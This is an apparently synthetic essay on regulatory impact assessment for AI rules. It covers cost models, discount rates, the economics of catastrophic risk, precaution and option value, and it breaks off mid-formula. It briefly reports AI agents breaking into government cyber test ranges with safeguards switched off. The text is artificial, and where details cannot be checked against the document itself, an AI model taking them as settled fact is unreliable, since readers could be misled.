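# Regulatory impact assessment when AI capabilities change faster than the appraisal cycle

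## How an impact assessment works and why it can go out of date

An impact assessment compares the expected effects of several policy options, including doing nothing, before a government adopts a rule. The officials who want the rule usually write it. Britain, the United States and the European Union all use some version of the method. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, sets out the principles for its staff in its *Better Regulation Guidelines* (2021) and the working methods in its *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025). The guidelines are internal instructions with no legal force outside the Commission.

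This method is unusually hard to use for rules on artificial intelligence. An assessment describes the technology as it stands at the time of writing, perhaps with a guess at how it will develop, but the rule does not apply until years later.

### From the problem to a net figure

An impact assessment starts by identifying a harm that markets and existing law fail to prevent. Officials state what they want to achieve, then construct a baseline, the assumed future without the rule, and measure every option against it. The baseline can differ from the present. The European Commission illustrates this with a rule that makes cars 10% more fuel-efficient. If drivers cover the same total distance as they do now, emissions fall by about 10%. If total distance grows by 20%, the same rule leaves emissions about 8% higher than today (they would be 20% higher without it), so a government that wants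 an absolute cut has to do more.

In some fields, analysts can use an existing baseline. The Commission's examples are its reference scenario for energy, transport and climate, its yearly outlook for farming, and a set of macroeconomic projections. The Commission lists none for AI, so analysts assessing AI rules largely have to build their own.

The assessment then sets out the options, which typically range from no action through voluntary codes to binding duties, and the costs and benefits of each. Direct costs include adjustment costs (a factory fits new filters to meet an air-quality limit) and administrative costs (the factory keeps a register of its emissions). Public authorities also spend money on inspections and court cases. Indirect costs fall on people the rule does not address, for example through higher prices or products that never reach the market.

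Benefits are usually harder to count than costs. Economists can infer what people would pay for quiet by comparing house prices on noisy and quiet streets, but the Commission warns that this method does not work for new assets or new users. Analysts must then use a questionnaire about a hypothetical choice or describe the benefit in words. AI regulation faces this difficulty because many of the products are new and some of the feared harms have never happened. Gibson and Tang, of the Harvard Kennedy School, argue that the uncertainty about costs and benefits, together with the potential for near-existential harm, puts AI proposals largely beyond standard cost-benefit analysis.

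Where analysts do have figures in money, they add them up across years. Most people prefer a benefit now to the same benefit later, so analysts reduce later amounts by a yearly percentage, the discount rate. The result is the net present value (NPV), the sum of a policy's benefits minus its costs with later years counted for less:

NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ, summed over the years t = 0, 1, 2, … T

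Here Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, r is the discount rate, and T is the last year the analysts consider.

Suppose a rule requires AI developers to report serious incidents to a regulator. Setting up the reporting systems costs €10 million in year 0. In each of the next three years, the rule costs another €2 million to run and prevents €6 million of harm, a net gain of €4 million a year. At a discount rate of 3%, those three gains are worth €3.88 million, €3.77 million and €3.66 million today, or €11.31 million in total. Subtracting the setup cost leaves a net present value (NPV) of €1.31 million, so the rule's benefits slightly exceed its costs.

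A sensitivity test repeats the calculation with one assumption changed. With a discount rate of 7%, the NPV falls but stays positive, at €0.50 million. Another test keeps the rate at 3% but assumes that by the third year developers have replaced the systems the drafters had in mind. The reports still cost €2 million that year but prevent nothing, and the rule loses €4.18 million. Over a period this short, whether the rule is worth having depends far more on how long its benefits last than on the discount rate.

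### Pricing a duty by the hour

For paperwork the Commission uses the Standard Cost Model, which prices a legal duty as hours of work times an hourly wage, multiplied by the number of cases. The European Commission writes it as price times quantity:

Administrative cost = Σ (P × Q) for new duties − Σ (P × Q) for duties the rule removes

P is the hourly labour cost, including overheads, multiplied by the hours one action takes. Q is the number of businesses multiplied by the number of actions each performs in a year. In one of the toolbox's examples, a firm's engineer spends 25 hours a year gathering information and its clerk spends 5 hours filling in the form. Elsewhere, the toolbox uses a population of 100,000 small and medium-sized firms. If the engineer costs €50 an hour and the clerk €30, each firm spends €1,400 a year, and all 100,000 spend €140 million. Analysts then subtract the cost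 of what firms would have done anyway. If that is 60% of the total, the burden of the law itself is €56 million.

To keep the calculation manageable, analysts assume that every firm complies and estimate costs for a "normally efficient" firm, often from a handful of interviews. They also leave out the cost of testing a product to obtain a certificate, because the Commission does not class testing as administrative. For an AI developer, the model would therefore include the cost of writing up a safety test but not the cost of running it, which may well be larger and counted under another heading.

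### Scrutiny before, evaluation after

Before the Commission proposes the law, a Regulatory Scrutiny Board provides an independent check of the impact assessment (European Commission, *General principles of better regulation*, 2023). A unit of the European Parliament's research service then reviews the quality of each assessment at the start of the legislative process (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025).

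Both checks come early, and legislators may later amend the proposal heavily. The Commission concedes in its toolbox that it cannot anticipate how member states will apply and enforce a law after amendment. The published figures therefore apply strictly to the proposal, not to the amended law.

Once a rule has been in use, officials evaluate it by comparing what happened with the situation before the rule, the baseline in the original assessment, or the result they had expected. Choosing between these is difficult when a technology changes quickly. A comparison with the years before the rule will credit or blame the rule for changes caused by the technology, and a comparison with the original baseline is only as accurate as that baseline.

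The appraisal cycle runs from the first evidence-gathering to the first evaluation. The EU's AI Act, a general law on AI systems that puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" uses, shows roughly how long a cycle can last. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) set the evaluation for five years after the law became applicable, which gives the last row of the table below.

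| Stage | Date | Distance from the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Preparatory work begins | 2018 | about 3 years before |
| Commission publishes the assessment | April 2021 | – |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | 3 years 4 months after |
| High-risk duties first due | August 2026 | 5 years 4 months after |
| First evaluation, on the 2021 plan | August 2031 | 10 years 4 months after |

That is about thirteen years in total, and the EU has since lengthened the interval by postponing the high-risk duties. The Commission's 2021 headline estimate covered compliance costs only "by 2025", before those duties were due.

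### How fast AI moved in 2026

Thirteen years may be reasonable for a law on drinking water. Whether it is too long for AI depends on how quickly the facts behind the estimates change, which several groups have tried to measure.

One measure of how fast AI is changing is the price of a given level of performance. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026), who work with the research group Epoch AI, calculated the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard tests of AI performance (benchmarks) at successive dates. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given level, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to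 4.7-fold two years later, so it would be a mistake to project the 13-fold rate across a whole appraisal cycle for one fixed level of skill. Roodman and Bye call benchmarks an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market.

Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling depend heavily on the method used. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built price indices from more than 21,000 posted prices. Using the methods that statistical agencies apply to software, Zhu found that prices fell by roughly 10% a year over 2025 and 2026. Adjusted for improvements in the models' quality, they fell by about half. The price per completed task stopped falling, because newer "reasoning" models generate so much more text for each answer that the saving on each unit of text disappears. An official estimating what AI will cost a firm in three years could therefore find credible evidence for either a steep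 fall in price or no change. These indices measure different things, so an assessment needs to make clear which one it relies on.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks their capability by "time horizon": the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, that an AI agent can complete half the time. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary reference page, METR's fit as of October 2026 shows this length doubling about every 129 days since 2023, or growing roughly sevenfold a year. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than most paid work. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

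Something similar happened to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. It builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks for AI agents to attack. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the institute reported the first model to complete an attack on its small, weakly defended network in April 2026, and by 1 December two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest range, which had stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every run they completed, whereas an older OpenAI model had failed every time. This new range took five months to build, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), and the better of the two models typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 to get through it. Henry de Zoete, who runs the institute, wrote,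 "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

Those runs were done with the models' cyber safeguards switched off and a misconfigured set-up, so they are evidence of what the models can do, not of what the public can do with them. Progress on tests also carries over unevenly to ordinary work. Epoch AI tried six leading models on its own staff's tasks, and none met its standard for an employee, according to a November 2026 report in its *Our latest work*. Still, the two AISI results were eight months apart, while the AI Act's high-risk duties were first due 64 months after the assessment.

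### Why quicker law is only part of the answer

Legal scholars use the term "pacing problem" for the general pattern in which laws respond to new technologies but never quite catch up. The term appears in the subtitle of a 2011 book edited by Gary Marchant and two colleagues. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) gives some reasons why the lag does more harm with emerging technologies. Regulators start with little information, the technology keeps changing after they act, the outcomes may be extremely good or extremely bad, and the people they regulate may respond by getting round the rule.

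Doing the assessment faster and passing the law sooner would shorten the lag, but regulators would know less when they acted. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society could change its course cheaply but does not yet know what needs changing. By the time the harms are plain, firms, customers and systems of equipment depend on it, and change is slow and expensive. If the Commission had finished its AI assessment in 2019, two years earlier than it did, it would have known less about what it was regulating. Waiting until 2026 would have given it far more knowledge, but the industry would have been much harder to redirect by then.

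The dilemma is only a tendency. Governments can gather knowledge early, which is roughly what Britain does when it pays AISI to attack its own simulated networks. They can also try to keep their choices reversible, as Collingridge himself advised. But the dilemma still means that a shorter appraisal cycle leaves less evidence to base decisions on.

### Four things that expire

Four parts of an impact assessment can go out of date separately: the baseline, the definition of what the law regulates, the cost per case, and the list of harms.

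The baseline goes out of date when the world without the rule turns out differently from the forecast. A use of AI that was too expensive for most firms in the year of the assessment may be nearly free when the duties start, so many more people are exposed to its faults and the rule prevents more harm than estimated. But if developers adopt a safety practice for their own reasons, a law that requires it achieves less than estimated, and also costs less.

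A legal definition goes out of date when its wording no longer identifies the things that worried the drafters. A law can define its subject by technique, intended use or some measurable quantity, and each choice assumes that what it relies on will stay stable. Epoch AI estimates that in the year to November 2026, the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while their raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A threshold written in raw computing power would therefore have become a less accurate measure of the activity it was meant to cover. In the Standard Cost Model, the definition also determines the number of businesses counted, so an outdated definition makes the cost estimate wrong too. Analysts can replace a forecast at any time, but only legislators or their delegates can change a definition written into law.

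The cost per case is the number of hours multiplied by the hourly rate. AI can draft documentation, which should reduce the hours, but someone still has to check the draft, and Zhu's finding on completed tasks is a reason not to assume that the saving will keep growing. The cost of testing may be rising. AISI spent five months on a range that the next models defeated at the first attempt, and anyone who has to show that a stronger model is safe will need a harder test than the last one. A single assessment could easily overestimate the cost of paperwork and underestimate the cost of testing.

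The list of harms that officials thought worth counting can also go out of date. Before April 2026 no AI model had completed even AISI's small network, and an official listing harms the winter before could have left out unaided AI attacks on well-defended companies without seeming careless. By December 2026 that omission would have been hard to defend. Sensitivity tests offer little protection against this error because they vary only the figures already in the calculation, and an unlisted harm has none. The European Commission tells its analysts to consider long-run trends and "plausible surprise events" when they build a baseline, which can lengthen the list if someone thinks of the event in time.

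## Theory: discounting and pricing catastrophic risk

An official who does think of a catastrophe in time still has to put a figure on it. The usual way is to multiply the probability of the event by the size of the loss, then discount the result for the years until it happens:

Present value of the expected loss = p × L / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here p is the probability and L is the monetary loss. Economists have argued most about the discount rate, r, largely because governments can choose and publish it. For AI, p and L usually matter more, but no reference source gives their values.

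### What discounting does to a distant loss

Suppose a catastrophe is certain to happen and will cost $1 trillion. Its present value depends on the date and the rate:

| Discount rate | Loss in 5 years | Loss in 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $906 billion | $372 billion |
| 3% | $863 billion | $228 billion |
| 7% | $713 billion | $34 billion |

Raising the discount rate from 2% to 7% makes a loss 50 years away look about eleven times smaller, which can by itself decide whether prevention is worth paying for. Much of the writing on discounting and catastrophe concerns climate change, where such periods are normal. For a loss five years away, the same increase reduces the present value by only about a fifth. Over that period, mistaking a 1-in-100 risk for a 1-in-1,000 risk is a far bigger error than choosing the wrong rate. So if the AI harms that worry a government would come within a few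 years, estimating the probability and value of the loss deserves most of the effort.

The one exception is a catastrophe that comes soon but causes permanent losses, because the discount rate then affects L itself. A permanent loss of $100 billion a year, starting next year, has a present value of $5 trillion at a 2% discount rate and $1.4 trillion at 7%.

### The official rates

In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the discount rates for regulatory analysis in Circular A-4. The 2003 version has two rates, 7% for effects on private investment and 3% for effects on consumption. The Biden administration replaced both with a single rate of 2%, according to *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* by EDGI, a group that monitors federal environmental data. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes that OMB reached 2% by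 almost the same method that had produced 3% twenty years earlier, using newer numbers.

The 2% rate did not last. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, OMB issued the new circular on 9 November 2023, applied it to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025, and rescinded it in February 2025. President Trump had ordered OMB to bring back the 2003 version, and its rates are in use again. EDGI reports that some experts object that the order conflicts with the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act, which sets requirements for such guidance. OMB published other discount rates in March 2026, but they apply only to leases and cost-effectiveness studies, not to regulatory analysis (OMB 2026). A US agency assessing an AI rule today would therefore report two values for the $1 trillion loss in 50 years, $34 billion and $228 billion.

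British officials take their discount rate from HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), the government's guidance on appraisal, which also covers regulatory impact assessments. The standard rate had been 3.5% since 2003, according to York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift*. In September 2026 the Treasury announced a cut to 3%, as Parashuraman reported for Reuters, and it updated the guidance with the new approach on 28 October. The cut followed an independent review by the economists Mark Freeman and Ben Groom. Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years (University of York, 2026).

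Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, proposed a rate of only 1.5% for "social insurance" projects, which pay off mainly when society is in deep trouble. Their examples are pandemic preparedness and measures against the largest terrorist attacks. They do not mention AI, but by their reasoning a rule against an AI-assisted pandemic might qualify, while a rule against biased hiring software would not. Both the standard and social-insurance rates fall further for distant years. A loss of £1 trillion in 50 years has a present value of about £251 billion on the standard schedule and £524 billion on the social-insurance one. For the same loss in five years, the figures are £863 billion and £928 billion, so the special rate changes little when the catastrophe is near.

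### Where a rate comes from: the Ramsey formula

Britain derives its rate from a formula that goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey and his 1928 paper *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*:

r = δ + μg

The first term, δ, is pure time preference, the yearly rate at which wellbeing counts for less only because it comes later. In the second term, μg, g is the growth rate of consumption per person and μ measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. If μ is 1, a person who becomes 1% richer values an extra pound about 1% less. In a growing economy, people will be richer in the future, so an extra pound will matter less to them, and μg is the rate at which its value falls each year.

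The old British rate had an extra term, L, for catastrophic risk (a different L from the loss above). L was 1%, which made the rate 0.5% + 1 × 2% + 1% = 3.5%. An earlier edition of the Green Book defined this risk as the chance of an event "so devastating that all returns from policies, programmes or projects are eliminated". A bridge, for example, would provide no benefits if no one were left to use it. At a risk of 1% a year, the chance of avoiding such an event for 50 years is about 60%.

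Including catastrophic risk in the discount rate makes sense for bridges, but not for a policy meant to reduce that risk. A more dangerous world would have a higher discount rate, which would make protection look less valuable. Analysts can avoid this by treating the danger as a hazard rate, the chance per year that the catastrophe happens if it has not happened yet, and counting any reduction in that rate as a benefit of the policy.

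Freeman and Groom kept the 1% but justified it differently. Most public projects deliver more when the economy is doing well, which makes them poor insurance, so their benefits should be discounted at a somewhat higher rate. They also subtracted 0.5% because the possibility of a rare economic disaster makes it more valuable to save for the future. With updated values, the formula gives 0.5% + 1.25 × 1.5% − 0.5% = 1.875%. They rounded this to 2% after comparing it with bond yields, a survey and foreign guidance, then added the 1% for risk to reach 3%.

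They also want to take the risk of obsolescence out of the discount rate, where the old L included some unspecified amount of it, and count it in the benefits. This is a clear improvement for AI rules. The reporting duty in the earlier example stopped preventing harm in year 3 because developers had replaced the systems it was meant for. A slightly higher discount rate in every year would have hidden that.

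The formula is also hard to apply to AI because AI could change g. If it raised growth to 5% a year, the formula would give a discount rate of 6.75%, using Freeman and Groom's other values without their disaster adjustment. If a catastrophe made consumption shrink by 2% a year, the rate would be −2%, and a future loss would count for more than an equal loss today. No single rate suits both futures. For the largest "transformational" projects, which may alter the growth of the whole economy, Freeman and Groom recommend a full analysis of people's welfare instead of a standard rate.

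Some lawyers would not discount irreversible harm at all. Winter, Van Ardsale and Frazier (2023), in *LawAI's thoughts on proposed updates to U.S. federal benefit-cost analysis*, argue that discounting assumes people can invest a resource now and have more of it later, and no investment brings back an extinct species. But Cass Sunstein and Arden Rowell pointed out in a 2007 article on discounting that if the rate is zero, so that a life saved in ten years counts as much as a life saved now, and money grows in the meantime, it always looks better to invest the money and protect people later. Freeman and Groom prefer to keep the discount rate unchanged and account for irreversible harm by valuing the options it would close off.

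### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The analysis so far has assumed that the size of the loss is known. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman worked out what happens when the loss could be almost any size and there are few data to estimate it from. He called the result the "dismal theorem".

1. Ask how much society should give up today to have one more unit of consumption, for certain, in the future. An extra unit is worth more to poor people than to rich people. If future consumption is C, with today's level set at 1, the extra unit is worth C^−μ, using the same μ as in the Ramsey formula. The answer is the average of C^−μ over all possible futures, reduced for time preference.
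2. Write C as e^Y, so that Y is total growth and a large negative Y means a collapse. The quantity to average becomes e^(−μY), which rises exponentially as the collapse gets worse.
3. Suppose Y follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and analysts know its mean and spread. Severe collapses then become rare even faster than the extra unit becomes valuable, and the average is finite.
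4. In reality, analysts have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. They might have underestimated it, so they have to allow for wider spreads too. Averaging over the possible spreads turns the bell curve into another distribution, Student's t, which has a fat tail: extreme losses become rarer so slowly that they can dominate the average.
5. The value of the extra unit still rises exponentially, but the probability now falls much more slowly than that. Their product grows without limit as the collapse gets worse, so the average is infinite.

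Step 4 has a large effect even in simple cases. If analysts know the true mean and spread of a normal distribution, the chance of a result at least five standard deviations below the mean is about 1 in 3.5 million. If they have to estimate both from six observations, the chance of an equally extreme result rises to about 1 in 350 under the standard calculation. More observations make the tail thinner, but it remains fat with any finite number.

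Weitzman then put a floor under consumption, at a level that depends on how much people value survival. With a floor the average is finite, and as the floor approaches zero it rises without limit. The invented figures below show how, with μ set at 2:

| Consumption falls to | Chance | Value of an extra unit | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |
| One hundredth | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
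| One thousandth | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 |

Each row is ten times less likely than the one above it and adds ten times as much to the total. The total is 0.1 after the first row and 11.1 after the third. It therefore depends almost entirely on where the analyst stops, and past experience is least useful for estimating the last rows.

Weitzman objected that a cost-benefit analysis can look precise even when a little-noticed assumption about the very worst cases determines its result. He did not conclude that society should spend everything it has on prevention.

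He was writing about the climate, but AI losses may have fat tails for different reasons. Losses from many separate accidents tend to average out. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) raises the concern that AI failures will be linked. Many products run on the same underlying model and can share its defects, and a fault in one system can spread through the networks it helps to run, such as power or water. This is a reason to expect large losses more often than a bell curve suggests, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how much more often.

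### Why most critics reject the infinite answer

The economist William Nordhaus, who built one of the first economic models of climate change, replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011). He accepted the mathematics but pointed out that the theorem holds only under special conditions. The tail has to be fat enough, and the value of an extra unit of consumption has to rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that people would give up almost everything to remove a tiny chance of ruin, which is not how they behave. Governments spend modest sums on watching for asteroids, for example, although a large one could kill everybody.

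Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, made the same objection to unlimited value in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011). If analysts limit what an extra unit can be worth, the average is finite even with a fat tail. In the table above, a limit of 10,000 leaves the first two rows unchanged and cuts the third from 10 to 0.1. Further rows add less and less, and the total approaches about 1.2. Pindyck also showed that a thin-tailed distribution can sometimes justify more spending than a fat-tailed one, because it may put more probability on losses that are severe but not extreme. A government can have good reason to act on a catastrophic risk without settling whether its tail is fat or thin.

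Willingness to pay for protection must also be finite for a simpler reason, which is that society cannot pay more than it has. Weitzman's infinite quantity is not this total but the price of one additional unit delivered with certainty in every possible future, including the most catastrophic.

The critics are right that the infinite answer comes from an unrealistic assumption about value, but Weitzman's difficulty remains because the total still depends on the limit. Raising the limit in the example from 10,000 to 1,000,000 increases the total from 1.2 to about 12. Somebody has to choose the limit, and no market price or observed behaviour shows what it should be for the collapse of a civilisation.

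### Several catastrophes at once

Governments have to consider AI risk alongside other catastrophic risks, such as pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. In the model in Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck's *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), catastrophes strike at random, each one destroys part of consumption, and society can eliminate any of them by permanently giving up a share of its consumption. Society may do better by leaving some projects to avert catastrophes undone, even if each project is worth its cost when assessed alone.

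Suppose society faces two catastrophes, with μ again at 2. It would pay up to 20% of its consumption to remove either one alone, and removing each costs 18%, so each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own. If society removes one, it keeps 82% of its consumption, and the greater safety is worth as much as multiplying that by 1.25, which gives 102.5, compared with 100 for doing nothing. If it removes both, it keeps 67.2% (82% of 82%), and the greater safety is worth as much as multiplying that by 1.5, which gives 100.9. Society therefore does best by removing only one, although removing both is still better than doing nothing.

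This happens because paying for the first project makes society poorer, so paying for the second is a greater sacrifice. The first project also improves the future, which reduces the gain from improving it again. With small projects, the effect is too weak to matter, so an ordinary impact assessment can handle a reporting duty that costs developers a few million euros. If a long ban on the most capable models cost several per cent of national income, a government would have to compare it with everything else it might do to prevent disasters. Impact assessments normally consider one law at a time and so leave out that comparison.

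### The value of a statistical life

Economists use the value of a statistical life to put a figure on L when people may die. Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying in a certain kind of accident, and each would pay €50 to remove it. Together they would pay €5 million to save, on average, one life, so the value of a statistical life is €5 million. This figure measures what people will pay for a small reduction in risk, not what a person is worth. Road-safety studies use it, and the economist Charles Jones uses it to estimate how much spending on AI safety would be justified.

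The method can still work for an event that would kill everybody. A 1-in-1,000 chance of human extinction gives each person a 1-in-1,000 chance of death. At the same rate, a person would pay €5,000 to remove that risk, which is a plausible sum in a rich country.

The value of a statistical life describes choices about small risks and does not scale linearly to large ones. At a 1 in 10 risk of death, the same arithmetic gives €500,000 per person, which most people do not have. The value also varies with income, so a figure from a rich country overstates what people in poor countries could pay.

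The figure also omits the value of humanity's survival, because people who say what they would pay for their own safety assume that their families, their country and later generations will carry on whatever happens to them. The method treats a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people as equal to 8,000 deaths scattered around the world, because the expected number of deaths is the same. Many people would consider the first much worse, since extinction would leave no survivors to rebuild and no future generations. An analyst can add a value for those losses, but has to base it on an ethical judgement, and it may be larger than everything else in the calculation.

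### Break-even analysis

If nobody can agree on the probability, analysts can turn the question round and calculate how likely the catastrophe would have to be for the rule to pay for itself:

p* = K × (1 + r)ᵗ / (e × L)

K is the cost of the rule today, L is again the loss, and e is the share of the risk that the rule removes. If the catastrophe is more likely than p*, the rule is worth its cost. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 recommends this kind of calculation when analysts cannot reliably quantify important benefits.

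Suppose a rule costs €1 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of a €1 trillion loss in five years. At a discount rate of 2%, the rule breaks even if the probability of the loss is 1.1%. At 7%, the threshold is 1.4%. The threshold at 2% rises to 11% if the loss is only €100 billion, or if the loss stays at €1 trillion but the rule removes only a hundredth of the risk.

This partly answers Gibson and Tang's worry that AI is beyond standard cost-benefit analysis, because people who disagree about the probability can still agree on the threshold. It also makes vague claims easier to test. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) reports no scientific consensus on the probability of human extinction from AI, but general agreement that it is above zero. In the example, a believable estimate of 2% would justify the rule, but "above zero" would not.

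The weak point in the calculation is e, the rule's effectiveness. A rule that does nothing to prevent a catastrophe is not worth having, however likely the catastrophe is, yet debates about AI risk concentrate on p, the probability. Analysts have hardly any evidence of how well a new kind of rule would work against an event that has never happened, so they may move their guesswork from p to e, where fewer readers will notice it.

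### The precautionary principle

Some lawyers would regulate without waiting for these numbers, on the basis of the precautionary principle. This principle, which comes mainly from environmental law, holds that when serious or irreversible harm is possible, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures. Druzin and colleagues argue that it is now a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI against the risk of extinction. They acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the principle's exact content.

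In this form the principle rules out one excuse for doing nothing but leaves open how much a government should do. Stronger versions would forbid an activity until someone shows it is safe. Sunstein, a legal scholar who later ran the White House office that reviews federal rules, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong versions contradict themselves. Banning a technology also creates risks, so a principle that forbids every risky choice would forbid both the technology and the ban. For example, if a government blocks an AI system that would have found a new antibiotic, people may die of infections the drug could have cured.

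Sunstein still thought catastrophes needed special treatment, and he proposed a narrower rule in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007). He gave three reasons. People tend to neglect very large losses when the probability is low. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits after they have left office. And sometimes nobody can assign probabilities, which calls for a different approach from a gamble with known odds.

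Sunstein's precautionary rule for catastrophic risk has several versions. Under the mildest, officials count the full expected loss from a catastrophe, however unlikely, which a good cost-benefit analysis would do anyway. A stronger version adds the social damage of mass death, which the value of a statistical life leaves out. A still stronger version allows officials to pay extra for a margin of safety, as homeowners do when they pay more for insurance than their average loss. The most demanding version applies when there are no usable probabilities. Officials then choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a method called maximin. Sunstein did not want officials to follow the rule regardless of cost, or to ignore catastrophic risks that the precaution itself may create.

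The main objection to precaution is that it accounts for a technology's possible harms but not its possible benefits. John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University, applied this objection to AI in *Accelerating AI* (2010). He argued that AI could help societies foresee and control the dangers of other new technologies, so holding it back could make people less safe. He also thought a ban would fail because rival states would not comply and nobody could check. He wanted governments to support the development of safe AI instead.

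Sunstein's milder versions can accommodate much of this objection because they use expected losses, so an analyst can count lost cures alongside possible disasters. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* describes both a technology and its regulation as bundles of opportunities and risks, which amounts to the same advice. McGinnis's point about rival states is harder to accommodate because it concerns whether a precaution would work at all, and so it lowers e in the break-even formula.

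Supporters of precaution can also reply that extinction is permanent, whereas delayed benefits usually still arrive. If the future benefits of AI are worth €100 trillion today, delaying them by a year costs about €2.9 trillion at a 3% discount rate. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of losing all of them by more than 2.9 percentage points, and a smaller reduction is enough if the analyst also counts the potential loss of existing people and property. But some losses from waiting are as permanent as extinction, because a patient who dies during that year cannot benefit from a cure that comes later.

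Maximin is much harder to defend against McGinnis. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), drew on John Rawls to say when maximin is reasonable. Decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, the alternatives must include outcomes they could not accept, and they must care little about any gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. The first two conditions may well hold for advanced AI, but the third does not hold for anyone who expects AI to cure major diseases or make poor countries rich, including many of the people who fear it most. The third condition is easier to meet when a precaution gives up few of AI's benefits. Requiring developers to report serious incidents gives up almost none, so officials can justify it on very little evidence, whereas a ban on training more capable models might give up a great deal.

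## Theory: the value of waiting and the value of acting early

A break-even calculation compares adopting a rule now with never adopting it. But a government that does not adopt a rule this year can usually adopt it next year, when it may know more. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known "option value". An assessment that leaves out option value can recommend a rule too early or too late.

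### From valleys to factories

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the basic result for land in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). A planner can develop a preserved natural area later but cannot restore a developed one. If the planner expects to learn more about what the area is worth in its natural state, preserving it for now has an extra benefit that a comparison of average costs and benefits misses, even if the planner does not mind risk. Claude Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showing that planners who replace each uncertain future value with its average take irreversible steps too readily.

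Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the idea to companies in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600 and makes one product a year for ever. The product sells for $200 now, but next year the price will move to either $300 or $100, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, building now has a net present value of $600, so the ordinary test favours building. But a firm could instead wait a year and build only if the price has risen, and that plan is worth $773 today. The firm loses a year of sales by waiting, but avoids owning a factory worth less than it cost.

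More uncertainty makes waiting more valuable. If a project's value moves up and down at random, the firm should invest only when that value reaches

V* = I × β / (β − 1), where β = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²)

Here I is the cost of the project, r is the interest rate and σ is the yearly volatility of the project's value. This simple version assumes that the finished project pays out a share r of its value each year. With r at 4% and σ at 20%, the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. With σ at 40%, the threshold rises to 3.7 times the cost. By the same reasoning, an official who is very unsure of a rule's benefits should require them to exceed its costs by a wide margin.

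### Two things that may be irreversible

That conclusion treats the rule as the factory. Some of a rule's cost is sunk, because a company that has redesigned or dropped a product to comply will not get its money back if the government repeals the rule. But the spread of AI may also be irreversible, like building in Arrow and Fisher's natural area. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of large language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. Pindyck weighed the two effects in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (2000). Sunk costs are a reason to wait and lasting damage is a reason to act early, so the better choice depends on how large each is likely to be.

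Suppose a rule costs 40 (in millions of euros, say) and stops all the harm from some new use of AI. There is a 30% chance that the use is harmful. If the government waits one period it finds out, and it then adopts the rule only if the rule is needed. Acting now costs 40 for certain. Waiting carries a 30% chance of suffering the first period's harm and then paying for the rule anyway:

Expected loss from waiting = 0.3 × (first-period harm + 40)

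If the first-period harm is 20, waiting has an expected loss of 18 and is much better than acting now. If the harm is 120, the expected loss from waiting rises to 48 and acting now is better. The two options have equal expected losses when the harm is about 93.

The first-period harm has to include everything that a later rule cannot repair. For example, a figure of 120 could be 20 of harm in the first period plus 100 of later harm that continues whatever the government does.

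Both irreversibilities fit into one condition. Acting early is a mistake if the use turns out to be harmless, and it wastes the sunk part of the rule's cost, S. Waiting is a mistake if the use turns out to be harmful, and it allows the lasting harm, H. With p as the probability of harm, the government should act now if

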